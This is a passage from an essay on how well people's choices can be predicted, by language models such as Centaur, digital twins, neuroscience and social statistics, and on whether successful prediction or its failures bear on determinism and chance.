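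The formula still has a noise parameter, and its success comes from a single experiment. Binz has also accepted that outsiders need to test the model. Whalen quotes him in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* as calling it "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have".

The missing explanation matters to the argument about determinism too, because Centaur's probabilities do not identify any prior event that locally determines a choice.

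### Larger models and more data

Centaur's successors suggest that making the model bigger does little to improve predictions on tasks it was trained on. Oh and Gobet compared models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, using the same transcripts. Averaged over 38 tasks, the models' losses for new people all lay between 0.509 and 0.537, which correspond to typical probabilities of 60 and 58 per cent. With more adjustable parameters in training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the one before, lowering the largest model's loss by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

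For experiments outside the training data, model size mattered much more. Losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for familiar tasks, but not for new ones. They acknowledge that the plateau could come from the training method rather than the data. Their test also added data only by including more people doing the same tasks, which doesn't substitute for knowing more about each person.

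In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection called Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Centaur again predicted people better than the model it was built from on tasks that were new to it. But the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant made predictions slightly worse in nearly every comparison, and in the Qwen family the gap grew with each generation. Overconfidence alone does not explain the decline, because the assistants' single most likely answer was also right less often. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite what it has learned about human biases.

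### Predicting a particular person

A model can predict people well by learning what most of them do, but it is harder to predict how one person will differ from the others. The Psych-201 study tested a popular shortcut, describing the person to the model before asking what they will do. The descriptions included details such as age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. They made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. The descriptions did not help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect how people behave.

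A person's behaviour may be more informative than a description of them. For *Cross-Centaur*, researchers in Japan collected data from 601 people in the United States, each of whom did up to six of twelve tasks. The tasks involved learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, judging patterns and sharing money. The model read a record of someone's choices in one task and predicted their choices in another. Its loss for new people was 0.04 to 0.08 lower than that of the original Centaur approach, depending on the type of task. This means that the typical probability it gave to the choice a person made was about 4 to 9 per cent higher in relative terms. For choices about risk and delay, for instance, that probability rose from 45 to 49 per cent when the earlier task was of a different type.

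Part of this improvement could come from training on these particular tasks, but altering the record of the earlier task showed that the gains depended on having the right person's record. So people do carry something from one task to another, such as a taste for exploring or a concern for fairness, but it accounts for only a small part of what they do. The model was also given each person's earlier choices in the new task, so these scores don't measure prediction from the old task alone.

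In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model's answers matched the person's own about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81 per cent of the time. The widely reported result that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves is the ratio of these two figures. Simulations based only on demographic details reached 71 per cent on the same scale.

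The 85 per cent is probably too high, because it measures the simulations against the rate at which people repeat their own answers, which is lower than the noise ceiling. For questions with two options, a repeat rate of 81 per cent would imply a ceiling of about 89 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the repeated gambles, and the simulations' accuracy of 69 per cent is 77 per cent of that. Surveys also mostly record opinions, which are easier to learn from an interview than what someone will do when money is at stake. The simulations by Park and colleagues matched people less well in economic games.

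Researchers at Columbia University carried out a broader test of such "digital twins" in 2025. They asked people more than 500 questions about themselves, then used the answers to simulate the same people in 19 new studies. The twins reached about 75 per cent accuracy, but so did simulations given only each person's demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because most people answer many questions in much the same way. A simulation can come close to nearly everyone's answers by giving the usual one, but the correlation depends on predicting how people differ. Detailed personal information improved the correlation, though not by enough to make the twins good copies.

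### Predicting how lives turn out

Researchers have had even less success predicting how people's lives turn out than predicting their answers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families by the time the children were 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it was in, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families, collected between each child's birth and the age of nine.

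The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. Their measure, R², is 0 for a forecast that gives everyone the average and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average for everyone. A simple statistical model with four predictors, chosen by an expert, did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

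Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later went back to 40 of the families to find out why, and published their findings in 2024. They combined long interviews with a mathematical breakdown of the errors. Some error arises because a model has not learned everything it could from the data, and more families or better methods would reduce it. The rest would remain even with the best possible model, because families with the same recorded data still have different outcomes. Surveys omit or badly measure things that matter, and they can't include events that have not happened yet. For example, a survey taken when a child is nine can't record a parent's death when the child is 12. Lundberg and colleagues therefore think we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

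Most of these outcomes were not the families' own choices, so the results are weak evidence that people are unpredictable, though they are sometimes cited as such. A landlord decides whether to evict a family, and an employer decides whom to lay off. Grades depend on teachers, illness and luck as well as on a child's effort. A forecaster who knew exactly how a mother would react to losing her job might still be unable to predict whether she would lose it.

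### Which choices are easiest to predict

Choices are easiest to predict when the person has a strong reason to prefer one option. In the model of gambles with β at 2, a difference in value of 2 points gives the better option a probability of 98 per cent. A difference of 0.1 gives it 55 per cent, so even someone who knew the person's values exactly would do little better than guessing. Binz and colleagues found a sign of this in nearly four million response times. People tended to take longer over choices that Centaur was less certain about, and Centaur's uncertainty was more useful for explaining response times than the cognitive models' uncertainty. Most laboratory experiments use fairly closely matched options, because a choice between 3 points and 300 would reveal little about how people decide. Their scores therefore probably understate how predictable people are in everyday life.

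Habits also help with prediction. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues analysed three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people. From the regularity of the records, they estimated that an ideal algorithm could predict someone's location from their past movements about 93 per cent of the time. The figure is high largely because people spend most of their hours in a few places, such as home and work. The records also located people only to the nearest phone mast. A method that relies on habit is likely to fail when a prediction would be most interesting, such as the week someone moves house or leaves a job. Centaur's successors have a similar weakness, since they predict much better in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

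The effect of distance in time is harder to isolate. The next key press in a session, an answer two weeks later and a child's grades six years later differ in much more than the length of the wait, so comparing them doesn't show how fast predictability declines. But a longer wait does add a difficulty that knowing more about the person can't remove. A forecaster who knows how someone would choose in any situation still has to work out which situations they will be in, and that depends on employers, illnesses, chance meetings and everyone else's choices. This is Bok's requirement of knowing everything that will affect the person in the meantime. It is easier to meet for the next key press because the experimenter controls most of what happens before it.

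## Whether the unpredicted remainder is chance

Every model of human choice makes errors. Even Centaur typically gave a probability of only 64 per cent to what people did. The errors could come from missing data, a poor model, the growth of tiny differences or objective chance, and each kind would need a different remedy.

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives an example of missing data. Someone has a favourite restaurant but avoids it whenever an ex-partner is walking in. Researchers who didn't record where the ex was would see unexplained variation, even though the person was following a strict rule. Recording the ex's location would remove the error. Error can also come from a poor model, which has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly. In that case, a better formula would be enough.

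In a chaotic system, predictions go wrong even if the model is right, and finer measurement only delays the errors. If some of the unpredicted remainder is objective chance, no measurement or model could remove that part.

### Restoring the same state

The ideal test for objective chance would be to put a person, and everything that affects them, back into exactly the same state and let them choose again, many times. If the choice ever differed, the earlier state and the laws of nature had not fixed it. If they always chose the same way, that would support determinism without proving it.

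Controlled coin tosses come near this test. They don't put every molecule of the coin back where it was, but small enough differences at the start don't affect how the coin lands.

Researchers can't return a person to an earlier state, but they can repeat the situation the person faced. Wang and Wilson did this with a gambling game called the Horizon Task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines. One pays more on average, but the player doesn't know which. The computer dictates the first four plays, so the player sees four payouts before making either one or six free choices, depending on the game. With one choice left, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better, but with six left, trying the other machine first can be worthwhile because what the player learns will help with later choices. People's choices become more variable when six remain, which psychologists call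 random exploration.

Wang and Wilson analysed the first free choice in each game for 65 students, who played about 150 games each. The researchers showed most games twice, several minutes apart, with the same four payouts in the same order, and didn't tell the students. If those payouts determined the choice, each student's two choices would always match. If instead the student picked the worse-looking machine with probability p, independently each time, the two choices would differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

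Students contradicted themselves, but less often than independent errors would imply, so some of their apparent noise was a repeatable response to something in the payouts that the usual model ignores. Wang and Wilson fitted a model with one noise component that stayed the same when a game repeated and another that changed. They estimated that the repeatable component made up 14 per cent of the variability, with a plausible range from 5 to 29 per cent. In tests on simulated players, their method underestimated the standard deviation of this component by about a third. A rough correction for that would raise its share to about a quarter.

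The other 86 per cent is only an upper limit on the share due to chance. It includes the effects of anything that changed between the two plays, such as where students were looking, whether they were fidgeting and what had happened in other games. Memory could also raise or lower the estimate, because a student who recognised a game might repeat the earlier choice or deliberately change it.

### More powerful models

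Wilson also took part in a much larger study that asked whether random exploration only looks random because the usual model is too simple. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined earlier Horizon Task experiments with 1,392 participants and 169,376 games. The usual model gives the probability of choosing machine a over machine b as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η)).

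ΔR is the difference between the machines' average payouts so far, and ΔI shows which machine the player has seen less of. α measures how much the player values new information, B is the player's preference for one side of the screen, and η is the noise. A larger η makes choices less predictable, and the fitted η was larger when six choices remained.

The researchers compared this formula with seven kinds of neural network, which can learn far more complicated relationships. If the extra variability came from patterns the formula missed, the networks should have detected them, and choices made with six remaining should have become nearly as predictable as those made with one. The table shows accuracy on games the researchers had kept out of the fitting, averaged over the networks.

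| Information used | Formula, one choice left | Formula, six left | Networks, one left | Networks, six left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current game only | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and who was playing | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Each person's first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Current game and earlier games | not tested | not tested | 78.4% | 73.0% |

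Without information about who was playing, the networks were no more accurate than the formula. With it, they fitted better, and the typical probability they gave to people's choices was between 62 and 65 per cent, compared with 58 for the formula. But a gap of six percentage points remained between the two kinds of game.

The first-game test was meant to rule out that the gap develops as people gain experience. It is weak evidence because only a tenth of the first games, about 140, were set aside for testing. Sampling error alone could easily produce the networks' gap of 7.5 points. The formula also beat the networks on this test, presumably because the networks had too few games to learn from.

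The test of earlier games has a different weakness. Four of the networks could carry information from one game to the next and learned to carry over little of it. However, they received only the dictated plays and payouts of earlier games, not the person's free choices. They could not have learned, for example, that someone tends to switch sides after each free choice, the kind of habit that predicted button presses in the brain-scan experiments.

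Luo and colleagues also found that predictions improved over the six free choices, as there was less left to gain from exploring. Predictions of the sixth choice were still less accurate than predictions in games with a single free choice. But the network had to predict all six choices from the four dictated plays and its own earlier predictions, while the player had also seen new payouts.

The paper's abstract concludes that random exploration "truly is substantially random", but its discussion more cautiously acknowledges that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity", because a network can find only patterns that are present in the data. The data did not include people's eye movements, fidgeting, attention or boredom. The study makes it less likely that the formula's simplicity explains the extra variability, but unrecorded factors could still explain it.

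A larger η does not necessarily mean that more noise enters the choice. Wang and Wilson point out that giving the payouts half as much weight has the same effect as doubling everything else in the comparison, including the noise. They found that the repeatable and changing components grew by similar proportions when more choices remained, as we would expect if people simply gave payouts less weight when they had time to explore.

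### Errors in learning

Noise may also enter before the moment of choice. The review *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (2022) notes that what researchers call decision noise can reflect a wrong model, a tendency to explore, or imprecise learning about rewards.

Errors in learning affect later choices differently from errors in choosing. Suppose someone thinks a machine pays 50 points, sees it pay 70, and should move their estimate a fifth of the way towards the new figure, to 54. If they mistakenly move it to 51, their next estimate starts from 51, so the mistake can affect several later choices. If they learn correctly but press the wrong button, their estimate is still 54.

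In 2019 Charles Findling and colleagues used this kind of difference to study a task in which payouts kept changing. They concluded that most choices of the apparently worse option came from imprecise learning rather than a wish to gather information. Brain activity and changes in pupil size partly predicted the variation in learning. Some of the noise in a purely behavioural model is therefore correlated with measurable changes in the body, though this doesn't show whether those changes were determined.

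Wang and Wilson suggest that imprecise calculation could also explain random exploration, since the best choice is harder to work out when six choices remain. A calculation can be imprecise because it contains chance events, or because the person uses a shortcut whose answer varies slightly with what else is on their mind.

### Noise in the brain

The unrecorded influences on a choice may be much smaller than a glance or a moment of boredom. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the synapse may or may not release the chemical that passes the signal on. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50 per cent for one kind of connection in slices of rat brain, and an estimate of about 10 per cent in the living animal. Release depends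 on small numbers of molecules, so their random movements don't average out.

Spikes themselves vary because they depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that open and close irregularly. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, used theory and simulations to show that this irregularity matters in very thin nerve fibres. In one type of fibre, the height of a single spike varied by up to 20 millivolts as it travelled, enough to affect the signal that controls neurotransmitter release at the synapse.

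Such small events could affect a choice only if the brain amplifies them. Nolte and colleagues ran the reset test on a simulated piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice, each time with different random numbers for synaptic release, ion channels and other noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in two unrelated runs.

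The researchers then fixed the random numbers, so that the same state always led to the same activity, and added a single spike to one neuron. The activity again diverged rapidly, though not as fast as before. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually had a similar effect. The simulated circuit was therefore chaotic, and it amplified the usual noise when that was switched on.

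Experiments on living animals also show that one neuron can have wide effects. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues added single spikes to neurons in the rat cortex and estimated that each added spike caused about 28 extra spikes in the neurons that the stimulated neuron connected to. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025) reports that adding spikes to one neuron in awake mice rapidly changed activity across the surrounding network.

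If human brains behave like this, approximately restoring someone's state would not work as it does for a coin. A difference of one spike could lead to quite different activity, so a person might choose differently in two almost identical situations even if every choice was determined. But a change in detailed activity need not change the decision. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, signals from outside the cortex briefly overcame the chaos and produced spikes with timing reliable to within milliseconds. A strong reason to choose one option might similarly outweigh small disturbances, while a nearly tied choice would be more sensitive to them.

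Neurons that follow strict rules can also produce irregular activity. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011), the output neurons fire deterministically, but their spikes look as irregular as those of a standard chance process, even when the model receives no outside noise.

Better measurement sometimes removes apparent noise in neurons. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015) reports recordings from neurons that respond when an animal's whiskers touch something. By measuring exactly how the whiskers moved and when they made contact, the researchers could predict brief windows in which a neuron would fire. The number of spikes after a touch varied by close to the theoretical minimum.

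When Minnick and colleagues forecast the spikes of neurons in mice, the neurons that fired most regularly were the hardest to predict. The correlation between forecast and outcome averaged 0.073 for these neurons and 0.151 for the irregular ones. One likely reason is that an internal rhythm drives the regular neurons, and the models had no measure of it. Small timing errors also lower the correlation score sharply when activity varies little.

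None of these cases shows that all neural noise has a hidden cause. Nolte and colleagues call synaptic release and ion-channel noise "truly intrinsic", but this means that the noise arises inside the cell rather than from unrecorded input. It comes from heat jostling proteins. In Newtonian mechanics, the molecules' positions and velocities would normally fix each collision, so a probability of release would only summarise untracked details. If quantum events affect the collisions and are matters of objective chance, amplification could carry that chance into brain activity.

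### Whether any observation could decide

Even if researchers could record far more than they do now, it would be unclear whether any record could distinguish chance from a determined process that looks like chance.

In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993), the philosopher Patrick Suppes gives an example from Newtonian mechanics. Two bodies of equal mass move around each other in elliptical orbits, while a third, too light to affect them, moves up and down on a line through their centre of mass, perpendicular to the plane of the orbits. An observer times each interval between the light body's passes through that plane and rounds it down to a whole number. Mathematicians have proved that for any sequence of whole numbers above a certain minimum, there is a starting state that produces it. If one number stands for heads and another for tails, every possible series of coin tosses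 has a starting state that reproduces it exactly. A deterministic system can therefore produce a record that looks completely random, so such a record is never enough to prove chance.

Werndl illustrates a broader result with a toy model of the temperature in London. It uses the same rule as the Freshman's model of the fish pond, but on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees. Suppose a thermometer shows only which of eight ranges the temperature is in. A reading between about 9.3 and 15 degrees is followed half the time by one between 25.6 and 28.9 and half the time by one above 28.9. Each of the other readings also has two equally likely successors. Tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between the two successors would produce records with exactly the same probabilities. This would be a Markov model, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one.

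A better thermometer would still not reveal the difference. The mathematicians Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss showed that, for many chaotic systems, every limited degree of precision has a matching Markov model. The model's states stay within the instrument's margin of error of the system's actual states, except perhaps in cases with a very small total probability. Werndl accepts that these exceptions must also be scattered irregularly, since an observer might notice them if they came at regular intervals. For some systems, including the temperature model, there need be no exceptions.

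The results also cover some physical systems, such as an ideal billiard ball on a table with a round obstacle. Each collision with the obstacle magnifies small differences in the ball's direction. Suppes concluded from these results that determinists can keep their view "knowing they cannot be empirically refuted", and that believers in chance can do the same. He called the issue transcendental, a term he adapted from Kant, because any general answer must go beyond the evidence.

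The philosopher John Winnie disputed this conclusion in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with the billiard table. If an observer divides the table into quarters and notes the ball's position every 30 seconds, the record will look highly random. If the observer uses squares two centimetres across and looks every tenth of a second, the record will not look so random, because the ball's recent positions show where it is heading.

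Suppes's conclusion requires a single chance model that fits at every level of precision, but the theorem supports only the claim that each level has some chance model that fits it. In the doubling map, for example, an instrument that reads 20 binary digits gives the first 19 digits of the next reading, and the last behaves like a coin toss. An instrument that reads 21 digits reveals that last digit in advance. A new chance model can treat the 21st digit of the next reading as the toss, but a 22-digit instrument will reveal that digit too, and the doubling rule stays the same throughout.

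Werndl agrees with Winnie in cases where observations can be made ever more precise. The deterministic model is preferable if finer observations always reveal more of the kind of detail it predicts, and the chance model is preferable if they show that there is no further detail. The choice is harder when a chance model already matches everything that current instruments can detect.

Werndl argues that indirect evidence can still help in this case. Observations of planets support Galileo's account of falling bodies on Earth, because Newton's mechanics connects the two. Likewise, if a deterministic model follows from Newton's mechanics, the theory's successes elsewhere support that model. A chance model made by blurring the deterministic one has no such support. The argument requires a well-confirmed theory from which the deterministic model follows.

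Nolland suggests that the distinction between determinism and chance may belong to our descriptions and not to reality. In a deterministic model, the starting state contains the information that picks out one possible history, while in a chance model random events supply that information as the history unfolds. If both models give the same histories the same probabilities, Nolland thinks we should believe in what they share and be much more cautious about where they differ.

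This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring determinism from a successful model, but it does not show that the distinction between determinism and chance is unreal. If the doubling map were literally true of something, the digits not yet observed would already exist, whereas they would not if a chance process had produced the same record. Nolland allows that there may be a fact about which kind of description is right, and that finer observations could rule out some models.

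### What this means for choices

Winnie's reply to Suppes is more convincing for billiard balls than for people. An observer can watch a ball more closely without changing its path much, but nobody knows how to record every molecule in a living brain, let alone without disturbing it. However, nobody has shown that Ornstein's theorem applies to brains. It concerns precisely defined mathematical systems, whereas a brain constantly receives new input and changes as it learns. The theorem therefore does not prove that it is impossible to find out whether choices involve chance, though practical limits may prevent it.

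Indirect evidence doesn't settle the matter either. We have no well-confirmed deterministic theory of choice to serve the role that Newton's mechanics has in Werndl's argument. The probabilities in the best models of synapses and ion channels don't establish objective chance, because they describe the combined effect of molecular movements. Whether those movements involve objective chance depends partly on how to interpret quantum mechanics.

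Luo and colleagues propose recording eye movements, fidgeting, pupil size and heart rate during the Horizon Task. If these measurements improved the predictions, they would lower the upper limit on how much chance contributes to choices. But no such experiment could show that chance plays any part, because any choice that remained unpredicted might still have an unmeasured cause.

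## The argument from successful prediction to determinism

Successful predictions of people's choices might show that chance plays no part in them, even though prediction errors do not show the opposite. People have argued from successful prediction to determinism for more than 250 years, first citing how well we know each other's characters, then social statistics, and now brain recordings.

### Character

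David Hume argued in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748) that we predict people as confidently as we predict objects. A condemned prisoner, he wrote, is as sure that his guards will stay loyal as that the axe will kill him, and in his cell he would rather try to break through the walls and bars than try to persuade the jailer. Hume was sure that a rich and honest friend would not stab him to steal his silver inkstand, and surer still that the friend would not hold a hand in the fire until it burned away. He thought someone who left a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross might as well expect it to fly away as to find it there an hour later.

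Hume concluded that human actions are as necessary as physical events. By necessity he meant only that events of one kind constantly follow events of another, and that we learn to infer one from the other. He believed that we have no other idea of necessity, even in physics. Successful prediction is therefore strong evidence of necessity in his sense, because reliable inference is one of the two parts of his definition. It is weaker evidence for determinism, which allows no exceptions anywhere, because experience covers only the cases people have observed.

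Hume thought that when people surprise us, their behavior has hidden causes. When a watch stops, a peasant can say only that it does not usually go right, but a watchmaker looks for the grain of dust that has jammed it. Similarly, an obliging person who gives a peevish answer may have a toothache or may not have had dinner. Hume was a compatibilist and did not intend this as an argument against free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* calls his statement of compatibilism the most influential there is.

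Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and everything outside him that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse". This resembles Hume's argument but runs in the opposite direction, because Kant began with the law that earlier events necessitate every event in time and inferred that complete knowledge would make perfect prediction possible. He had no record of successful predictions, and his inference did not depend on one. He still held that the man is free, because he thought that causal necessity applies to people only as they appear in time and not as they are in themselves. He dismissed the idea that an action is free so long as its causes lie inside the person, calling this "the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat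 that turns by itself once somebody has wound it up.

### Social statistics

In the 1820s France began to publish yearly counts of crimes and convictions, and other countries soon did the same. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed how little the totals changed. Jahoda (2015) explains in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* that Quetelet wanted to apply the mathematical tools of astronomy to society. His 1835 book used French court records from 1826 to 1831. In a passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he wrote that we can know in advance how many people will become murderers, forgers and poisoners, "almost as one can foretell the number of births and deaths". He argued that society creates the conditions for these crimes and the criminal is its instrument. On reflection, he found this comforting, because it meant better institutions and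 education could reduce the totals.

According to Hacking (1983), in *Nineteenth Century Cracks in the Concept of Determinism*, Quetelet accepted that free will applies to individuals and denied only that it influences society as a whole. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857). He held that people act from motives, that motives result from earlier events, and that anyone who knew all those events and their laws could predict the action with certainty. He offered statistics as proof. London had between 213 and 266 suicides each year from 1846 to 1850, and Buckle inferred that in a given state of society a certain number of people must end their own lives.

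The best-known recent argument of this kind is in *Determined* (2023), by the neuroendocrinologist Robert Sapolsky. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz and the philosopher Adina Roskies explain that Sapolsky discounts the experiments that predict choices from brain activity. He argues instead from regularities, such as the effect of early childhood hardship on adults' choices, that the world is deterministic and that we have no free will.

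### Brain recordings

Haynes and Harris rely on the experiments that Sapolsky discounts. Nahmias quotes both of them in Scientific American's *Why We Have Free Will*. Haynes told *New Scientist* that "our decisions are predetermined unconsciously a long time before our consciousness kicks in". Harris wrote that a scanner that detected people's choices before they were aware of them would cast doubt on whether they consciously control their own minds. Haynes also made a narrower claim in a 2011 passage, which Fischborn (2016) quotes in *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will*. He says there that the findings address one intuition, that brain activity has not fully determined the outcome when we decide.

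Harris thinks a scanner that predicted every choice perfectly would expose free will as an illusion. Nahmias and two colleagues put a similar case to hundreds of students in Georgia. In their story, a woman called Jill wears a brain-imaging cap for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict everything she thinks and does, even when she tries to fool them. More than 80 per cent of the students believed such technology was possible, but 87 per cent said Jill still had free will. Their answers are evidence about what people mean by free will, not about whether they have it. But they do mean that Harris can't assume perfect prediction, or even determinism, would rule out free will.

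### The premises

With free will set aside, all three forms of the argument need something like these premises:

1. Someone can predict choices of a certain kind from prior conditions with high accuracy.
2. The best explanation of this accuracy is that those conditions determine the choices.
3. What holds of these choices holds of choices in general.

It follows that choices are determined. This is a weaker claim than determinism about the world, since it leaves open whether there is objective chance in, for example, the decay of a radium atom. Most people who use the argument are trying to establish only this weaker claim.

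### How accurate the predictions are

Hume's examples easily satisfy the first premise. His prediction that a friend will not stab him for his inkstand, for instance, would almost always be correct. But such choices are easy to predict because nobody has any reason to choose the alternative, and predicting difficult choices equally well would be much more impressive. Buckle's totals were also fairly accurate, though they were not predictions about any particular person.

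Brain recordings have not predicted decisions accurately enough to support this argument. Forecasts made several seconds before a decision have been right about 60 per cent of the time. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz argue that such a score may reflect only a leaning towards one option rather than a firm decision, and that any accuracy short of nearly perfect may be ambiguous in this way.

They also warn that the analysis can inflate a score. Some digital filters smooth a recording by mixing each moment with the moments that follow it, so activity from the movement itself can seem to occur before the movement. Analysing a recording through a sliding window can cause the same problem. A two-second window dated by its midpoint, for example, includes one second of data from after that time. A decoder can then appear to predict a choice partly because its input includes data from after the supposed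 time of the prediction.

Haynes and Harris could reply that the technology will improve, and it probably will, especially as researchers record from more electrodes inside the brain. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz doubt that better AI alone will improve predictions much soon. They point out that we can't forecast weather more than a few days ahead, and they consider the atmosphere far simpler than the brain. But predicting whether someone will press left or right doesn't require predicting every neuron, just as we can say that July in London will be warmer than January without forecasting any day's weather. Still, nobody has done the experiment yet, so it can't count as evidence for the first premise.

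Writing in Scientific American, the three also argue that neuroscientists should demand especially strong evidence before denying free will, because a mistake would be harmful. They regularly receive distressed emails from people who have read that science has disproved free will. This is a good reason for scientists to be careful about what they announce, but it doesn't affect how probable the evidence makes determinism.

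### What a perfect record would show

Suppose the technology does improve, and a predictor gets 100 choices right in a row. We can judge how well this supports the second premise by comparing how probable the run would be on different hypotheses. If each prediction independently has probability p of being right, the probability of 100 successes is p^100.

| Hypothesis | Probability of 100 correct predictions |
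| --- | --- |
| Choices are determined and the predictor is perfect | 1 |
| Choices are determined and the predictor is right 99% of the time | 0.37 |
| Chance remains, and each prediction is 99.9% likely to succeed | 0.90 |
| Chance remains, and each prediction is 99% likely to succeed | 0.37 |
| Chance remains, and each prediction is 90% likely to succeed | under 0.00003 |

The run is strong evidence against a 10 per cent chance of failure, because it is more than 37,000 times as probable if choices are determined and the predictor is perfect. But it is only about 1.1 times as probable on that hypothesis as on a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Someone who began by thinking these two hypotheses equally likely should raise their confidence in determinism with a perfect predictor from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent.

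The second and fourth rows are the same, and would still be the same if the run included errors. The record shows how often the predictor succeeds, but not whether its failures come from chance or from missing information. So a decoder's 60 per cent accuracy is not evidence for determinism over chance unless there is an independent reason to expect that accuracy from one and not the other.

A longer run would rule out smaller chances. If the predictor's error rate is q, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 successes, and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require about three million successes in a row. At one choice a minute for 16 hours a day, that would take eight and a half years,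 and an error rate of one in ten million would still be possible.

A defender of the second premise has a good answer to this. A single error would have refuted the hypothesis of a perfect predictor and determined choices, whereas someone who believes in chance could have accommodated almost any record by adjusting q afterwards. If they had treated every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the run of 100 would have had an average probability of only 1/101 on their view. The evidence would then favour an error rate of exactly zero by 101 to 1.

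But a believer in chance need not start with such a wide range. If chance events among particles mostly average out in the brain, we should expect any chance left in a choice to be tiny. If q is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1 per cent, the run has an average probability of about 0.95, so it is almost no evidence against chance. The serious rival to determinism is therefore virtual determinism, which also implies that the predictor would nearly always be right.

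The second premise is also weak because it refers to *those* conditions, the ones the predictor used. Nahmias points out in Scientific American that brain activity can't in general determine what we do four seconds later, because we can react to changes in less time than that. Otherwise, he writes, we would all have died in car crashes. A volunteer whose scan indicates the left button would probably press neither button if the fire alarm went off.

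A determinist can rightly say that the complete prior conditions include whatever is about to set off the alarm, as well as the state of the brain. But this changes the argument. The predictor used conditions that did not fix the choice, and nobody has predicted anything from the complete conditions, which might have fixed it.

### Stable totals and open choices

Social statistics raise a different difficulty, because the argument draws a conclusion about individuals from accurate predictions of totals. If someone tosses 10,000 fair coins independently, the expected number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. About 95 times in 100, the total will lie between 4,900 and 5,100. A statistician who forecast 5,000 heads each time would nearly always be within 2 per cent of the truth, but could not predict any single toss better than by guessing.

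Nothing forces the total number of heads to stay near 5,000. If the first 9,000 tosses happened to give 4,600 heads, which is 100 more than average, the remaining 1,000 would still give about 500 on average, not the 400 needed to bring the total back to 5,000. The total is stable only because departures in opposite directions tend to offset each other, so Buckle had no reason to think that a social law overrides anyone's will.

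The French philosopher Charles Renouvier gave this reply in the 1850s. He argued that a free act looks from the outside just like a lottery draw, and that a long series of draws produces regular totals. Hacking also quotes a scene from Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854), in which a young man brought up on statistics has become a thief. He tells his father that out of so many people in positions of trust, so many will be dishonest, and asks, "How can I help laws?" But a forecast of the number of thieves does not determine that he will be one of them.

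In 1860 William Farr, a leading official statistician in Britain, accepted that accidents and crimes follow laws, but said that ventilating a mine replaces one law of accidents with another. A forecast of next year's total therefore assumes that conditions will stay much as they are. *How John Venn's attempt to refute historical determinism with probability theory* traces how the dispute contributed to applied statistics. It says that Buckle's determinism also prompted Venn, a logician, to write *The Logic of Chance* (1866).

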